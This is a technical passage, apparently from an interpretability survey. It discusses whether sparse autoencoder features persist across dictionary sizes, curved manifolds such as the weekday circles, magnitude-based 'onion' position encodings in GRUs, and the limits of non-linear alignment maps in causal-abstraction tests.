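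The persistence result is stronger, but a matching threshold of 0.7 doesn't exclude curved features. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced decoder vectors and a larger one covers it with 16. Each of the eight is then within 11.25° of one of the 16, a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, however the two sets are rotated. All eight would count as persistent even though their directions are arbitrary. Peng and colleagues also used a stricter criterion that would reject all eight, because it accepts a match only if neither vector has another candidate. For SAEs trained on different texts, this criterion hardly lowered the share of matches, which remained between 25% and 57%. Crowded circles therefore can't account for many of those matches.

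The proof of recovery largely assumes that such circles don't exist. It requires every combination of strengths between 0 and 1 to be reasonably likely, whichever features are active. On a circle of fixed size, the strengths depend on one another, so most combinations never occur.

It is also unclear how far results from embeddings of whole texts carry over to activations for single tokens, where the weekday circles were found. Peng and colleagues propose testing ordinary language-model activations next.

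Comparing feature similarity across SAE sizes may distinguish separate atoms from a curved manifold. In one of their measurements, the median cosine similarity among features for words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 in an SAE with 32,768 features to 0.008 in one with 131,072, as it should if the larger SAE has separated the atoms. If an SAE covers a curved manifold patch by patch, a larger dictionary should instead bring neighbouring vectors closer together. The same measurement on ages or character counts could settle the question, but initial letters can't because they have no continuous order.

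### Doubts about single features

Bhalla and colleagues took nearly the opposite position six months earlier. They argue that when sparse features cover a manifold in patches, only the whole group has geometric meaning, so someone who inspects one feature at a time will miss the concept or invent a false one. Their view also explains why two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different features, because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways.

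Peng and colleagues also needed 12 features together to recover the year, so the two positions are closer than they look. The remaining disagreement is over whether each of the 12 features exists in the model or is a piece of something larger that the SAE split up. Persistence across dictionary sizes is good evidence that most directions in these embedding models aren't arbitrary pieces. It doesn't establish this for the month features specifically, and roughly 30% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs did not persist.

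In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, Mendel bases these doubts on a test of understanding in which someone is given a complete list of a model's features, with the texts on which each is active, and asked to build an equivalent activation space. If superposition fully explained the activation space, they could place the feature vectors in any nearly perpendicular arrangement. But then the days of the week would be in no particular order, and the copy would lack information that the original has. Mendel allows that a table of correlations between features might supply the missing information, though it is debatable whether a very large table counts as an explanation. The month and colour shapes of Peng and colleagues suggest that firing patterns can sometimes supply this information.

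Mendel's second worry is that features may be a by-product of a space where distance reflects meaning. In such a space, sentences about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and sentences about other boats. An SAE would find "blue" and "boat" there, even if the model computed with the distances and had no such units. These clusters could also persist across SAEs of different sizes. Peng and colleagues have a partial answer, since ordinary clustering produced ever smaller clusters as the number of clusters grew, while their larger SAEs kept the broad features and added narrow ones.

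Smith's more general objection is that a model can behave as if it followed a rule without representing the rule anywhere. For example, a chess program that searches ahead might rank moves in the same order as one that computes an explicit rule from the board, yet contain no single quantity that corresponds to the rule. In such a case, a complete list of features would leave out part of how the model works. Smith was also pessimistic because the strong form seems to predict that large enough SAEs converge on one true set of features, and in 2024 Smith knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models. The persistence result is such evidence, but so far only for embedding models.

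### Position stored as size

The "onion" representations described by Csordás and colleagues are a better candidate for real non-linearity. They encode a token's position in the size of its vector, and they appeared in small GRUs that had to store a sequence in a single vector and then reproduce it.

A simplified version works like the digits of a decimal number. Give each token a fixed vector $e$, and store a sequence of three tokens as

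$$x = e_1 + 0.1\,e_2 + 0.01\,e_3 .$$

The network can read the first token from the largest part, subtract it, and read the next from what remains.

The scheme's vectors still add up, but it violates the linear requirement that scaling a feature's vector change only the feature's intensity. Multiplying a token's vector by 0.1 should give a fainter version of "this token comes first", but here it gives "this token comes second".

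A linear probe can't read the second token either. Suppose there are only two tokens, with vectors $+1$ and $-1$ along one line, and ignore the third position. The sequences then have these values:

| First token | Second token | Value of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| − | − | −1.1 |
| − | + | −0.9 |
| + | − | 0.9 |
| + | + | 1.1 |

The second token alternates between its two values along the line, so no threshold separates them. The scheme therefore does not meet the survey's definition, just as it does not meet Olah's.

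This shows that training can produce a non-linear representation when a network has to fit a lot of information into a small vector. There are reasons to doubt that large language models do the same. A transformer keeps a separate activation for every token and can access earlier ones through attention, so it doesn't need to pack a sequence into one vector. A GRU that reproduces a sequence can also remove one layer of the onion at each step, whereas a transformer would have to remove them all within a fixed number of network layers.

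Interference is a further obstacle. In 4,096 dimensions, an unrelated feature of strength 1 typically adds about 0.016 along any given direction, which is more than the third token's 0.01. Normalisation is a weaker argument than it seems, because it removes the overall length of an activation but preserves the relative sizes of its parts, which the onion depends on.

### Limits on the search for non-linear structure

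Linear methods can miss onion representations. But Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 against allowing unrestricted non-linear maps from activations to concepts, because such maps can match a network to almost any algorithm.

A network is usually said to implement an algorithm if we can translate its activations into the algorithm's variables, swap a variable between two inputs, translate back, and get the output that the algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search allows only rotations as translations. If any translation were allowed, and different prompts produced different activations, we could use one that identifies the prompt from its activations, runs any algorithm we like on that prompt, and outputs the result as a variable found in the network. To translate back, we could choose any activation that makes the network give the required answer.

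A lookup table with one entry for each of the 49 weekday prompts could make the model appear to compute a rotation around a circle, an ordinary sum that it later converts to a day, or the alphabetical rank of the answer. All three would pass the swapping test perfectly. Feucht and colleagues could tell the first two apart only because their method was too limited to fit both. Such a table would also work for a network with random weights, provided its outputs varied enough, because the table would do all the computation. A perfect score would therefore show nothing about what training had produced.

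Mendel similarly warns that a very non-linear probe can find structure in the data that the model cannot use, and suggests restricting the search to what the model could compute from the activation. A later layer begins with normalisation and matrix multiplication, so it makes sense to start with linear maps. Researchers who claim a non-linear representation can go beyond linear maps if they state their rule in advance, such as "project onto this plane and take the angle" or "remove the largest part and read the next". They can then fit the rule on some values, test it on others, and try it on an untrained network, where it should fail.

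When there are few prompts, as with the weekday probes, even a linear map needs a limit on how many dimensions it can use.
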